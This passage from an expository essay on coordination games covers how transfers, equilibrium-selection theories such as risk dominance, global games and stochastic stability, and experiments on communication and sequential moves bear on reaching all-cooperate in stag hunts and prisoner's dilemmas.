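When only one player cooperates, the total is 7. A rule that gave the lone cooperator more than 4 of it would solve this problem by making cooperation dominant. But both rules pay each player 5 if everyone cooperates, so a proposer who expects all-cooperate has no reason to prefer the safer one. Players in Li and Schweinzer's model are indifferent between the two rules, and Li and Schweinzer say they are not trying to make the equilibrium unique. People negotiating a real agreement may overlook the same problem if they discuss only how to divide the gains from success.

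### Transfers without a binding promise

Players sometimes share money after a game without having promised to. A selfish player would keep everything, and a partner who expected that would ignore the possibility of a transfer. Aoyagi, Nishimura and Okano (2017) tested this with 124 students at Osaka University in *Efficiency and Voluntary Redistribution under Inequality*. Their games had an efficient equilibrium that favoured player 1 and an inefficient one that paid both players the same. In one game, the efficient equilibrium paid 160 to player 1 and 80 to player 2, while the inefficient one paid 100 to each.

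The chance to make transfers after play raised coordination on the efficient equilibrium, even though nobody was bound to pay. The effect was stronger in games like this one, where player 2 would otherwise prefer the inefficient outcome. Player 1 gave more, and more often, when player 2 had chosen the action for the efficient equilibrium. The students' roles stayed fixed and their partners changed every round, so player 1 wasn't repaying an earlier favour from the same person. In these games, though, the efficient action was also the better one against a partner who chose at random, so the experiment doesn't show that voluntary transfers would lead players to cooperate when cooperating is the riskier choice.

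Computer scientists have given similar powers to software agents that learn by trial and error. Willis and colleagues (2025) describe how Hughes and colleagues let agents agree on joint actions, and how Christoffersen and colleagues later added payments to such contracts. Willis and colleagues note that it isn't clear how much the agents should pay, and that contracts covering every joint action in every situation are burdensome to write. Their own later scheme, in which agents exchange fixed shares of their rewards, doesn't specify actions. In a stag hunt, either kind of scheme still has to pay a lone cooperator enough to cover its loss.

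## Predicting which equilibrium will be played

When a transfer leaves both all-cooperate and all-defect as equilibria, a designer needs to know which one people are likely to play. Economists try to predict this from the payoffs alone, using several theories of *equilibrium selection*. Most of these theories give the same prediction for two players with two actions each, but in larger groups their predictions can differ enough to change which scheme looks best.

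### The better outcome and the safer one

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it. In a stag hunt, all-cooperate payoff-dominates all-defect. *Risk dominance* depends on what players lose by guessing wrong about each other. In a game with two players and two actions, we multiply the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. If the game is symmetric, the risk-dominant equilibrium's action is the better response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action.

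The two criteria conflict when the better outcome is also the riskier one. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, suppose each player gives the other a share t of their payoff. A player who unilaterally switches to defection from all-cooperate loses 6t − 1, and a player who unilaterally switches to cooperation from all-defect loses 2 − 6t.

| Share t | Loss from leaving all-cooperate | Loss from leaving all-defect | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
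|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | all-defect |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| 3/10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | all-cooperate |

Both equilibria exist for shares between 1/6 and 1/3, and risk dominance switches halfway, at 1/4. Payoff dominance favours all-cooperate throughout.

When players are alike and the reward is fixed, all-cooperate becomes risk dominant once the reward exceeds the midpoint between greed and fear. That midpoint is 1.5 in the first ditch game, so the bond of 1.5 produced an exact tie. The 40% share made all-cooperate risk dominant, because a neighbour lost 0.6 by leaving all-cooperate and 0.4 by leaving all-defect. The joint bonus of 2 was too small, because a neighbour lost only 1 by leaving all-cooperate and 2 by leaving all-defect. It would have to exceed 3 to make all-cooperate risk dominant.

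In Game 1 of the experiment by Charness and colleagues, offers of 12 and 16 also give a tie. Each player loses 4 by leaving either equilibrium, so the product of their losses is 16 at both. Within the range where both equilibria exist, all-cooperate is risk dominant whenever the two offers add up to more than 28. This may help explain why players cooperated more after larger combined offers, even when smaller ones were enough to sustain all-cooperate.

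These calculations assume that payoffs measure what players care about. If the payoffs are money, players' attitudes to risk also matter. *Playing it Safe* (2023) points out that the standard results don't establish whether the prediction still holds when risk aversion changes. In the game with T = 6, for example, players who value money by its square root would switch at a share of about 0.27 instead of 0.25. The difference is small here, but a designer who aims for the exact threshold could miss it.

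### Why a promise to cooperate may carry no information

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. The intuition is that players who could talk would agree on the better equilibrium, so they should be able to reach it without talking. An example in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) makes this less convincing. Suppose you can accept a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, yet many people would hesitate, perhaps even after talking to the stranger.

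The equilibrium is hard to predict because cooperating is best for each player only if the other cooperates. Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that each player has reason to expect cooperation only if the other has reason to expect it too. All-cooperate is better for both players, but that alone doesn't give either of them a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

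Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking before the game may not get players out of the all-defect equilibrium. In his example, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 8. Suppose you have decided to defect. You would still like the other player to cooperate, because you would get 8 instead of 7. You would therefore promise to cooperate whether you meant it or not, and the other player, knowing this, learns nothing from your promise.

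According to Gold and Colman, this argument persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the payoff-dominance principle. Harsanyi's *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) instead estimates a probability for each equilibrium from the strength of the players' incentives, and selects the most probable one. Risk dominance, which he and Selten had ranked below payoff dominance, fits this approach better because it also depends on how strongly each player prefers one action to the other.

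Aumann's argument applies only when a defector gains from the other player's cooperation, that is, when T is greater than P after transfers. This holds under all three transfers in the first ditch game. Under the bond, a neighbour who stays home gets 2.5 if the other digs and 0.5 if not. But in the five-player project, a player who stays out gets 0 whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by misleading them.

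Rewards that the players pay each other can make promises more believable, because a player who persuades the other to cooperate and then defects must still pay the reward. In Game 3 of the experiment by Charness and colleagues, if player 1 offers 20 and player 2 offers 16, each reward equals what its payer would otherwise gain by deceiving the other. All-cooperate and all-defect both remain equilibria, but neither player gains from a false promise.

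According to *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), Joseph Farrell found the argument that such promises are worthless compelling if players choose their action before their message, but less clear if they speak first and decide afterwards. The paper's experiment partly supports Aumann. When both players had announced that they would cooperate, they did so more than 96% of the time if a defector's payoff did not depend on the other player's choice, but less than half the time if it did.

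Gold and Colman favour a different answer, *team reasoning*. Each player asks what would be best for the group and then does their part, rather than asking what is best for themselves given what the others will do. If everyone knows that everyone reasons this way, they reach all-cooperate. That could well describe a close-knit group, but strangers signing a contract can't usually be sure that the others are thinking as a team.

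### Slight doubts about the payoffs

Risk dominance also has a gap, since it isn't obvious why a player should assume the other is equally likely to choose either action. Gold and Colman object that the other player is reasoning about the same game. If a 50:50 guess were the right starting point, both players would respond to it in the same way, so each could predict the other's action with certainty and the guess would be wrong.

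*Global games* provide a better justification for the 50:50 belief by deriving it from small private errors in how each player observes the payoffs. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme prove that with two players and two actions, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leads players to the risk-dominant equilibrium as these errors shrink.

An example that Morris and Shin (2000) work through in *Global Games* has the same incentives as the first ditch game with a reward H for digging. Greed is 1 and fear is 2, so both equilibria exist if the neighbours know that H lies between them. Now suppose the parish pays in grain of uncertain quality, and each neighbour privately estimates what the reward is worth. They start with no idea of its value, their errors are independent and normally distributed, and the difference between their estimates has a standard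 deviation of 0.1. The elimination goes as follows:

1. A neighbour whose estimate is below 1 stays home whatever the other does, and one whose estimate is above 2 digs whatever the other does.
2. A neighbour whose estimate is just above 1 thinks there is almost an even chance that the other's is below 1. Digging would gain almost nothing if the other digs and lose almost 1 if not, so this neighbour stays home too. The same reasoning covers every estimate up to about 1.12. From the other end, everyone with an estimate above about 1.88 digs.
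3. Knowing this, neighbours with estimates up to 1.20 stay home and those above 1.80 dig. The next round moves these limits to 1.26 and 1.74, and further rounds bring both of them towards 1.5.

The only strategy that survives is to dig if your estimate is above 1.5 and stay home if it is below. A neighbour whose estimate is exactly 1.5 thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the 50:50 belief is now a result of the model instead of an assumption. Making the errors smaller shortens each step but doesn't change the cutoff of 1.5.

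Surprisingly, even tiny errors in estimating the reward can stop the neighbours from digging together. Suppose both estimate it at 1.4. Each is almost certain that the reward is above 1.2, almost certain that the other is almost certain of this, and so on through many levels. If it were common knowledge that the reward was above 1.2, digging together would be an equilibrium. In the global game neither digs, because after enough levels they are no longer almost certain.

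Real people don't reason through dozens of levels, and Morris and Shin don't claim they do. They show that a much simpler procedure leads to the same action. Each player estimates the payoffs, treats every possible proportion of cooperators among the others as equally likely, and chooses the action with the highest average payoff.

### The average gain in a larger group

The same procedure works for a group of identical players whose actions are strategic complements. In a group of five, a player whose estimate is at the cutoff is equally likely to hold any rank among the five estimates. The number of others with higher estimates, who will cooperate, is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so we average the gains from cooperating over these five cases. In the five-player project, the gains of −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3 average −1, so the theory predicts all-defect.

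The next table applies the same calculation to the transfers that left both equilibria in place.

| Transfer | Average gain from cooperating | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | all-defect |
| Equal sharing of the total | 0.6 | all-cooperate |
| Bonus of 10 each if all five cooperate | 1 | all-cooperate |
| Reward of 2 for each cooperator | 1 | all-cooperate |

Each of these transfers reverses the prediction. A reward just above 1 for each cooperator is enough, whereas eliminating the all-defect equilibrium takes a reward above 5. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) uses this gap to design smaller subsidies. The method doesn't apply to the reward of 5.1 for a lone cooperator, because that transfer removes the strategic complementarity the argument depends on.

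A *potential function* gives the same prediction. It assigns a number to each outcome so that when one player switches, the number changes by the amount that player gains or loses. For the project, we can set it to 0 at all-defect and then add each player's gain from joining, one player at a time.

| Cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0 | −5 | −8 | −9 | −8 | −5 |
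| Total payoff | 0 | −5 | −6 | −3 | 4 | 15 |

An outcome is a pure equilibrium if no single player's switch raises the potential. Here the pure equilibria are all-defect and all-cooperate. Monderer and Shapley suggested in 1996 that when there are several, players might settle on the one with the highest potential. Here that is all-defect, which has a potential of 0, compared with −5 for all-cooperate. When the players are alike, the potential of all-cooperate is the average gain multiplied by the number of players, so the two methods always agree. Morris and Shin report a proof by Ui that the outcome with the highest potential is robust to small doubts about the payoffs. This means that if the payoffs are almost certainly the stated ones, there is an equilibrium in which the players almost always choose that outcome, however the remaining doubt arises.

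The potential leaves out the effect of a player's cooperation on the others, so it can be highest at an outcome that is bad for everyone. Equal sharing corrects this because it gives all players the same payoff, and that common payoff is itself a potential function. The outcome with the highest total payoff therefore always has the highest potential. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, all-defect remains an equilibrium under an equal split. But all-cooperate is risk dominant, because a player who leaves it loses 1.5, while one who leaves all-defect loses only 0.5.

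In games with more actions or players who differ, global games give less definite predictions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) proves that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one can depend on how the errors are distributed. Morris and Shin mention a model of currency attacks with one large trader and many small ones, in which the prediction depends on who is better informed. With two actions and identical payoffs, the prediction doesn't depend on these details. In Morris and Shin's three-player example, the limiting cutoff is still the one that equal chances would give, even though two players have far more accurate information than the third.

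Uniqueness can fail when the uncertainty has several dimensions. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes a result by Veiel on two-player games with many actions, in which certain cycles of better responses can stop the elimination of strategies before a single outcome remains. The paper shows that such cycles can't occur if one common factor, such as a demand shock, scales the returns to every action. The average gain is a fairly safe guide for a designer trying to influence a simple choice, but less so when the negotiation is over effort levels or involves one dominant participant.

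### When everyone sees the same information

The elimination argument depends on private information. If the players also share a good public estimate of the payoffs, each can be fairly sure what the others believe, and the game can again have several equilibria.

Suppose the parish publishes a forecast of the grain's value, and the true value is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Morris and Shin's formula guarantees a single equilibrium only if the neighbours' private estimates have a standard deviation of no more than about 0.034. If a better forecast cuts the first standard deviation tenfold, to 0.01, the limit for private estimates falls about a hundredfold, to about 0.00035. More precise public information therefore requires much more precise private information to guarantee a single equilibrium.

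This is a serious limitation for payoff-linked transfers. Everyone who signs a binding contract usually knows its terms, so the private doubts have to come from elsewhere, such as each player's own costs. Market prices can also reveal what others think. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among the main criticisms of the approach, along with the difficulty of identifying the private and public signals in real life.

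Even when the equilibrium remains unique, public news can affect behaviour more than its accuracy justifies, because each player knows that the others have seen it. If the forecast is pessimistic, a neighbour with an encouraging private estimate may still stay home because they expect the other neighbour's estimate to be somewhat worse. A designer can therefore do harm by announcing bad news that everyone already suspected.

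The prediction also depends on other assumptions about beliefs. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds that a unique equilibrium becomes more likely if players start with different beliefs about the payoffs and know this. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) finds that players who don't know how accurate their information is lean towards an action whose payoff is constant. In the five-player project that action is staying out, so information of unknown accuracy about the benefits would make all-defect even more likely.

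Letting players share their private estimates may help, but only if they have reason to be honest. Morris and Shin describe work by Baliga and Morris showing that players can report truthfully and reach the efficient outcome if a player who plans to stay out doesn't benefit from the other's investment. If that player does benefit, they have an incentive to exaggerate, as in Aumann's argument.

### Occasional mistakes over a long time

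Another group of theories assumes little reasoning. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied populations that play the same game repeatedly. In their models, people usually choose whatever would have done best against recent play, but occasionally make a mistake. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a substantial part of its time there when mistakes are extremely rare.

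To find the stable equilibrium, we count the mistakes needed to leave each one. Suppose 100 people meet in random pairs to play the game with T = 6 and a share of 3/10. Cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting if more than 20% of the others cooperate, so about 20 simultaneous mistakes are enough to leave all-defect, while leaving all-cooperate takes about 80. When mistakes are rare, 20 at once are far more likely than 80, so in the long run the population is almost always at all-cooperate. With a share of 1/5, the numbers are reversed and all-defect is stable. The stable equilibrium changes at a share of 1/4, which is also where risk dominance changes.

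The long-run prediction may take too long to come true to be useful. If everyone reconsiders in every round and errs 5% of the time, 20 or more out of 100 people will err in the same round about once in ten million rounds, or about 26,000 years at one round a day. In a group of ten, two mistakes in the same round are enough to switch the equilibrium, and the average wait is about 12 rounds. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, the starting point will therefore be more useful to a designer than the long-run prediction.

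Change is much faster when people respond only to those near them, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. To illustrate his argument, suppose the 100 people stand in a circle and each plays with the two on either side. With a share of 3/10, one cooperating neighbour is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. If two neighbours cooperate by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the people next to them join in the following round. Without further mistakes, cooperation reaches the whole circle in 49 rounds. But with a share of 1/5, one defecting neighbour is enough to make people defect, and defection can spread just as quickly. Starting a scheme in a small cluster therefore helps only if the transfer makes all-cooperate risk dominant.

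A more basic objection is that the prediction can change if people make mistakes at different rates in different situations, as James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996. Suppose the share is 3/10 and people err 10% of the time at all-cooperate but only 0.001% of the time at all-defect. Twenty mistakes at all-defect are then less likely than 80 at all-cooperate, so all-defect becomes the more durable outcome. But people who are doing badly may experiment more, which would make all-defect less durable. Without evidence on how people err, counting mistakes is only a rough guide.

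How people learn also affects which equilibrium they reach. Robson and Vega-Redondo found in 1996 that if people copy whoever earned the most, the population may settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead of the risk-dominant one.

A population may never settle on either equilibrium. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, study people who observe the actions of a sample of others and choose the best response to that sample. If everyone observes the same number of others, and more than one, the population almost always ends up at all-cooperate or all-defect. If some observe only a few others and the rest observe many, a mixture of cooperating and defecting can last.

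The ditch game with the 40% share fits one of their numerical examples. Cooperating is the better choice in that game if more than 40% of the others cooperate. Suppose 55% of a large population each look at two people and cooperate if either of them did, while the other 45% know exactly what everyone is doing. If 18% of the population is cooperating, the well-informed people all defect, because 18% is below 40%. About a third of the people who look at two others see at least one cooperator, and a third of 55% is about 18%, so the share of cooperators stays the same. The share returns to 18% after a small disturbance, and about 30% of pairs keep choosing different actions.

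If more than two thirds of the population looked at only two people, cooperation would take over from any starting point with at least some cooperators. Poorly informed people can help a population leave all-defect because seeing one cooperator is enough to persuade them to cooperate. Arigapudi and colleagues find the same kind of lasting mixture when people differ in how often they make errors, even if error rates are only moderate. They suggest housing and used-car markets as real cases, since professionals there deal with first-time buyers and sellers. A transfer scheme that mixes experienced and new participants might behave similarly.

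### Where the theories disagree

With more than two players, it isn't clear what risk dominance should mean. Van Damme and Carlsson's paper on stag hunts compares several definitions that agree for two players and shows that they generally differ for more. We can see this in the project by adding a bonus that each player receives only if all five cooperate, and asking how large it must be for each theory to predict all-cooperate.

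| Theory | What decides the prediction | Joint bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | which equilibrium pays everyone more | 0 |
| Product of losses | what each player loses by leaving each equilibrium alone | 2 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | the best response to their model of first guesses | about 3.7 |
| Global games and potential | the average gain when 0 to 4 others are equally likely to cooperate | 5 |
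| Resistance | the gain when each of the others cooperates with probability one half | 16 |
| Fewest mistakes | how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium | no bonus is enough |

The product of losses, which Werner Güth proposed as a criterion in 1990, ignores what happens when only some players cooperate. In Harsanyi and Selten's version, each player first assumes that the others will either all cooperate or all defect, with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the project without a bonus, an outside observer would conclude from this that each player will cooperate with probability 3/8. Players then respond to that forecast, treating the others' choices as independent, and defect because their expected gain from cooperating is −2.

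Güth and Kalkofen's *resistance* measures how confident players must be that each of the others will cooperate before they prefer to cooperate themselves. In the random-group model of Peña and colleagues, it also determines which outcome a population is more likely to reach from a random starting point. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example in which one action is risk dominant but a population reaches it from less than half of the possible starting points.

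The last row of the table assumes that the same five players keep playing and reconsider their choices one at a time. Three mistakes are enough to leave all-defect and two are enough to leave all-cooperate, whatever the bonus, because the bonus doesn't change the critical mass. If players make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more, as in the common *logit* model of choice, the size of the bonus matters again and its threshold is 5, the same as for the potential.

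A fixed reward for each cooperator avoids this disagreement. Apart from payoff dominance, which always predicts all-cooperate, every theory in the table switches its prediction to all-cooperate at a reward of 1. If everyone cooperates, a reward of 1.1 costs 5.5 in total, while a joint bonus of 5.1 would cost 25.5 and the theories' predictions would still differ. A designer who can afford to pay for individual cooperation should probably do so, even if the amount is too small to remove the all-defect equilibrium.

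A stricter test avoids the choice between these definitions. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, call an equilibrium *p-dominant* if each player's action is best whenever they think the probability that all the others will play their part is at least p. Morris and Shin report a result by Kajii and Morris that an equilibrium is robust to small doubts about the payoffs if the players' values of p add up to no more than 1. With five identical players, cooperating must therefore be worthwhile for someone who is only 20% sure that everyone else will cooperate, even if nobody else cooperates the rest of the time. In the project, players need to be 62.5% sure. All-defect also fails the test, because its value of p is 37.5%, above the 20% limit. A joint bonus of 17 would be enough for all-cooperate to pass.

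In Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment, behaviour departed far from these predictions. The average gain from cooperating was −3 in both the High and the Low treatment, and every theory in the table except payoff dominance predicts all-defect in both. Yet most High groups succeeded when a single vote was enough to link the games. Those groups had played together before, and the vote may have changed what they expected of each other. The resistance calculation at least ranks the two treatments correctly, since to prefer cooperating, a player needed to think each of the others would cooperate with a probability above 62.5% in High and 87.5% in Low.

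## Leaving all-defect without changing the payoffs

Sometimes a transfer leaves both all-cooperate and all-defect as equilibria, and nobody can improve the transfer because the contract is signed or the money has run out. The players' expectations of each other can still change. Economists have tried several ways of changing them in the laboratory, using games in which cooperating is risky but pays everyone more if it succeeds.

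### Why large groups fall to the lowest effort

The best-known of these experiments comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In their *minimum-effort game*, each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice in the group limits what everyone gets:

payoff = $0.20 × lowest effort in the group − $0.10 × own effort + $0.60

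As in Bryant's model, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Here, a player who deviates alone loses 10 cents for each step away from the others' effort. The seven equilibria pay each player from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7, but a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10.

Groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds without talking, and were told the lowest effort in their group after each round. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that their first choices varied widely, but 72% of the students reached the lowest possible effort within ten rounds. When pairs with the same payoffs stayed together, 90% of the players reached the highest possible effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend.

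Comparing only efforts 1 and 7 shows why group size matters. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7, and loses 60 cents if any of them chooses 1. A player should therefore choose 7 only if the chance that *all* the others will do so is above one half. In a pair, the player must be more than 50% sure of one person, but in a group of 15 the player must be more than about 95% sure of each of the other 14, if they choose independently.

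For pairs, this calculation gives a tie, so it doesn't explain why fixed pairs did so well. They probably succeeded because the same two players met repeatedly. It can be worth choosing 7 for a few rounds to get one partner to do the same, but in a large group this fails if even one member doesn't respond.

More time may help larger groups too. Berninghaus and Ehrhart reported in 1998 that one of six groups reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds, while five of six did in 90. But players also earned less per round in the longer games, so it isn't clear whether the extra rounds or the lower pay per round helped.

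Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, varied the two separately with 78 groups of four in Copenhagen, and neither made a difference. Only 3 of 38 groups reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds, and 4 of 40 in 50 rounds. Players who had chosen more than the minimum usually lowered their choice to match it. Effort cost more relative to its benefits than in the game of van Huyck and colleagues, which made success harder, but the groups were much smaller. A designer shouldn't count on a group to leave a bad equilibrium on its own if it is given enough time.

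### How much doubt people tolerate

Two-player stag hunts allow a more direct test of risk dominance. In 2001, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three such games. In each, a player had to be at least 80% sure that the other would cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice, so risk dominance predicted all-defect in all three. The games differed in how much a player lost by choosing wrongly, relative to what the pair would gain by moving from all-defect to all-cooperate.

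*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) includes these games in a pooled dataset of eight experiments with 970 people. In one of the three games, cooperation fell from 70% in the first round to 55% in the eighth. In another, where the loss from a wrong choice was ten times as large by this measure, it fell from 53% to 31%. So cooperation depended on more than the break-even probability.

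The loss from a wrong choice may not be the reason, though. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* points out that the games also differed in relative riskiness, meaning how widely each action's payoffs varied. Increasing the loss from a wrong choice had no effect when the experimenters held relative riskiness constant, but changing the riskiness alone changed people's choices sharply.

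Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which people played 16 stag hunts in each of 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. In every game, each player earned 90 points if both cooperated and 60 if both defected. The table shows how the 70 people in the main version played six of the games.

| Defecting against a cooperator (T) | Cooperating alone (S) | Confidence needed to cooperate | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
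|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

All-cooperate is risk dominant in the last three rows. People generally cooperated more when they needed less confidence that others would cooperate, but cooperation did not jump when the required confidence fell below 50%. Only 40% cooperated in the fourth row, where all-cooperate was slightly favoured. Half cooperated in the first row, where all-defect was strongly favoured, perhaps because a lone cooperator lost only 20 points there. A designer who can still adjust a transfer should therefore set it well past the point where all-cooperate becomes risk dominant.

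In one game where all-cooperate was risk dominant, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another, even though the payoffs were the same. People cooperated more when they played one game at a time instead of 16 together, so these percentages don't transfer directly to other settings. Attitudes to risk seem to matter little, since paying people in a way designed to make them risk neutral hardly changed their behaviour.

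### Announcing an intention to cooperate

Letting players talk takes almost no effort, so it is the obvious remedy to try first. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested it in a stag hunt where two cooperators got 1,000 points each, a defector got 800 whatever the other did, and a lone cooperator got nothing. According to Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, both players cooperated in 0% of cases without messages, 53% when one player announced an intended action, and 90% when both did.

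A defector in that game gains nothing from the other player's cooperation, so Aumann's doubt about promises doesn't apply. Charness tested three games where it does apply, with 162 students in Barcelona. Two cooperators got 90 each, two defectors got 70 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got 80. A cooperator facing a defector got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the game. In each pair, one player sent the other a written message.

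| | Both cooperated |
|---|---|
| No messages | 19% of cases |
| Sender announced cooperation, then chose an action | 90% of cases |
| Sender chose an action, then announced cooperation | 46% of cases |

The first two rows are strong evidence against Aumann's argument. A lone cooperator's payoff made almost no difference to the success of messages, even though the confidence needed to cooperate ranged from two thirds to seven eighths. The third row supports Farrell's view that the argument is stronger when players choose their action before their message. Success in that version varied a lot between groups, and Charness couldn't distinguish it statistically from success without messages. People should therefore make their announcements before they decide what to do, and everyone should know that this is the order.

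Charness also tested messages in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders announced cooperation 80% of the time, but players defected 90% of the time. A transfer that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt is useful even if all-defect remains an equilibrium, because players can then gain by keeping their word.

Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, ran a stag hunt online with 136 participants across six versions and found that one-way messages produced more cooperation than two-way messages, the opposite of what Cooper and colleagues found. In the last five of 15 rounds, both players cooperated 20% of the time without messages, 90% with one-way messages and 51% with two-way messages. When both players sent a message, both announced cooperation only 62% of the time, and people cooperated only if they saw two favourable announcements. The exact figures are uncertain because each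 version had about 20 people, but the explanation is plausible and suggests that the problem grows with the size of the group. If five players independently announced cooperation as often as Agranov's participants did, all five would do so only about 30% of the time.

In Agranov's second game, all-cooperate gave the pair the same total as in the first, but one player received the whole gain over all-defect. Both players cooperated only 2% of the time without messages, and 27% or 28% with them. When only one player could send messages, most senders didn't propose cooperating. If a transfer scheme gives one side nearly all the gains, talking may do little to help it produce cooperation.

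*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested language models in a four-player stag hunt with and without a round of messages, and found that communication helped the models cooperate.

A leader's one-way appeal to many people avoids the confusion of mixed announcements, but each listener must still believe that enough of the others were persuaded. Suppose an appeal makes every player 90% likely to cooperate. In the five-player project, joining is worthwhile if each of the others is more than 62.5% likely to join, so 90% is more than enough. In a 15-player minimum-effort game, the chance that all 14 of the others choose the highest effort is only 23%, so a player who understands this should ignore the appeal. A review of earlier experiments in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) fits this pattern. It concludes that communication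 and leadership bring very small groups to the best equilibrium but have mixed results in somewhat larger ones. Leaders should probably appeal only for projects that can succeed without everybody.

### Moving one at a time, where others can see

In the five-player project, joining costs 5 and brings the joiner 2 for every other player who joins, so nobody wants to join alone when everyone chooses at once. Now suppose the players decide in turn, see all earlier decisions, and cannot reverse their own. We can solve this game by backward induction, starting with the last player's choice.

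1. Player 5 joins if at least three others have joined, since three others make joining worth 1.
2. Player 4 joins if at least two have joined. That makes three, so player 5 joins too, and player 4 gets at least 1.
3. Player 3 joins if at least one has joined, because players 4 and 5 will then follow.
4. Player 2 joins in any case. Even if player 1 stayed out, the last three would follow player 2, who would get 1 instead of 0.
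5. Player 1 can therefore expect everyone else to join, and gets 3 by joining too.

All-cooperate is the only subgame-perfect outcome, even though the payoffs are unchanged. Moving in sequence removes the fear of cooperating alone, because each player's decision now influences the later ones. Visible moves can't secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where the last player gains by defecting whatever the others have done.

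Real players might not trust everyone after them to reason this way. Suppose all the earlier players have joined, and a player thinks each later one will join independently with the same probability. Player 1 joins only if that probability is above 62.5%, which is no lower than when everyone chooses at once. But player 2 needs only 50% and player 3 only 25%. Players 4 and 5 gain by joining even if nobody follows. So it makes sense for the people who are most confident in the group, or who would lose least by joining alone, to go first.

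The argument fails if moves are hidden. Player 5 then has to guess how many have joined, and an early joiner can't influence anyone. If everyone expects the others to stay out, nobody joins, just as when they all choose at once. The argument also fails if moves are reversible, because Player 5 can see that four people have joined but can't be sure they will stay. If everyone can withdraw until a deadline, only their choices at the deadline count, and all-defect is again an equilibrium. For the argument to work, a player has to lose something by withdrawing, such as a deposit or work already done.

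There is less experimental evidence for having people decide in sequence than for letting them send messages. Gong and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Hess and others that used a security game like their own. In that study, coordination often failed when people invested at the same time, and improved when they decided in sequence.

A recent experiment suggests that a visible investment can help even when players make their final choices at the same time. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025), over 600 people played a repeated stag hunt in pairs. In each round, both players first decided whether to pay for a lasting increase in what the pair could earn together. They then saw each other's decision and chose between a team task and a safe individual task. Gill and colleagues found evidence that players read an investment as a sign of what the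 investor would do next, which made sense because the investment was worthless unless both chose the team task.

Most pairs in that experiment cooperated, but they invested too little, and only 43% earned the highest payoff available. This is a milder failure than in the older experiments, where effort fell to the lowest level. However, each investment also increased the payoff from cooperating, so signaling can't account for all of the cooperation. Pairs did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions, or had tended to choose the cooperative action in earlier stag hunts.

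### Starting small and choosing partners

Since pairs often succeed where large groups fail, a group might start as a pair and grow. Roberto Weber tested this in 2006 by slowly adding players to small groups in the minimum-effort game. According to Riedl and colleagues, groups of up to nine reliably stayed above the lowest effort but rarely reached the best equilibrium. With 12 members, about a third of the groups sometimes reached it. This is a clear improvement on groups that start large, which almost never do this well.

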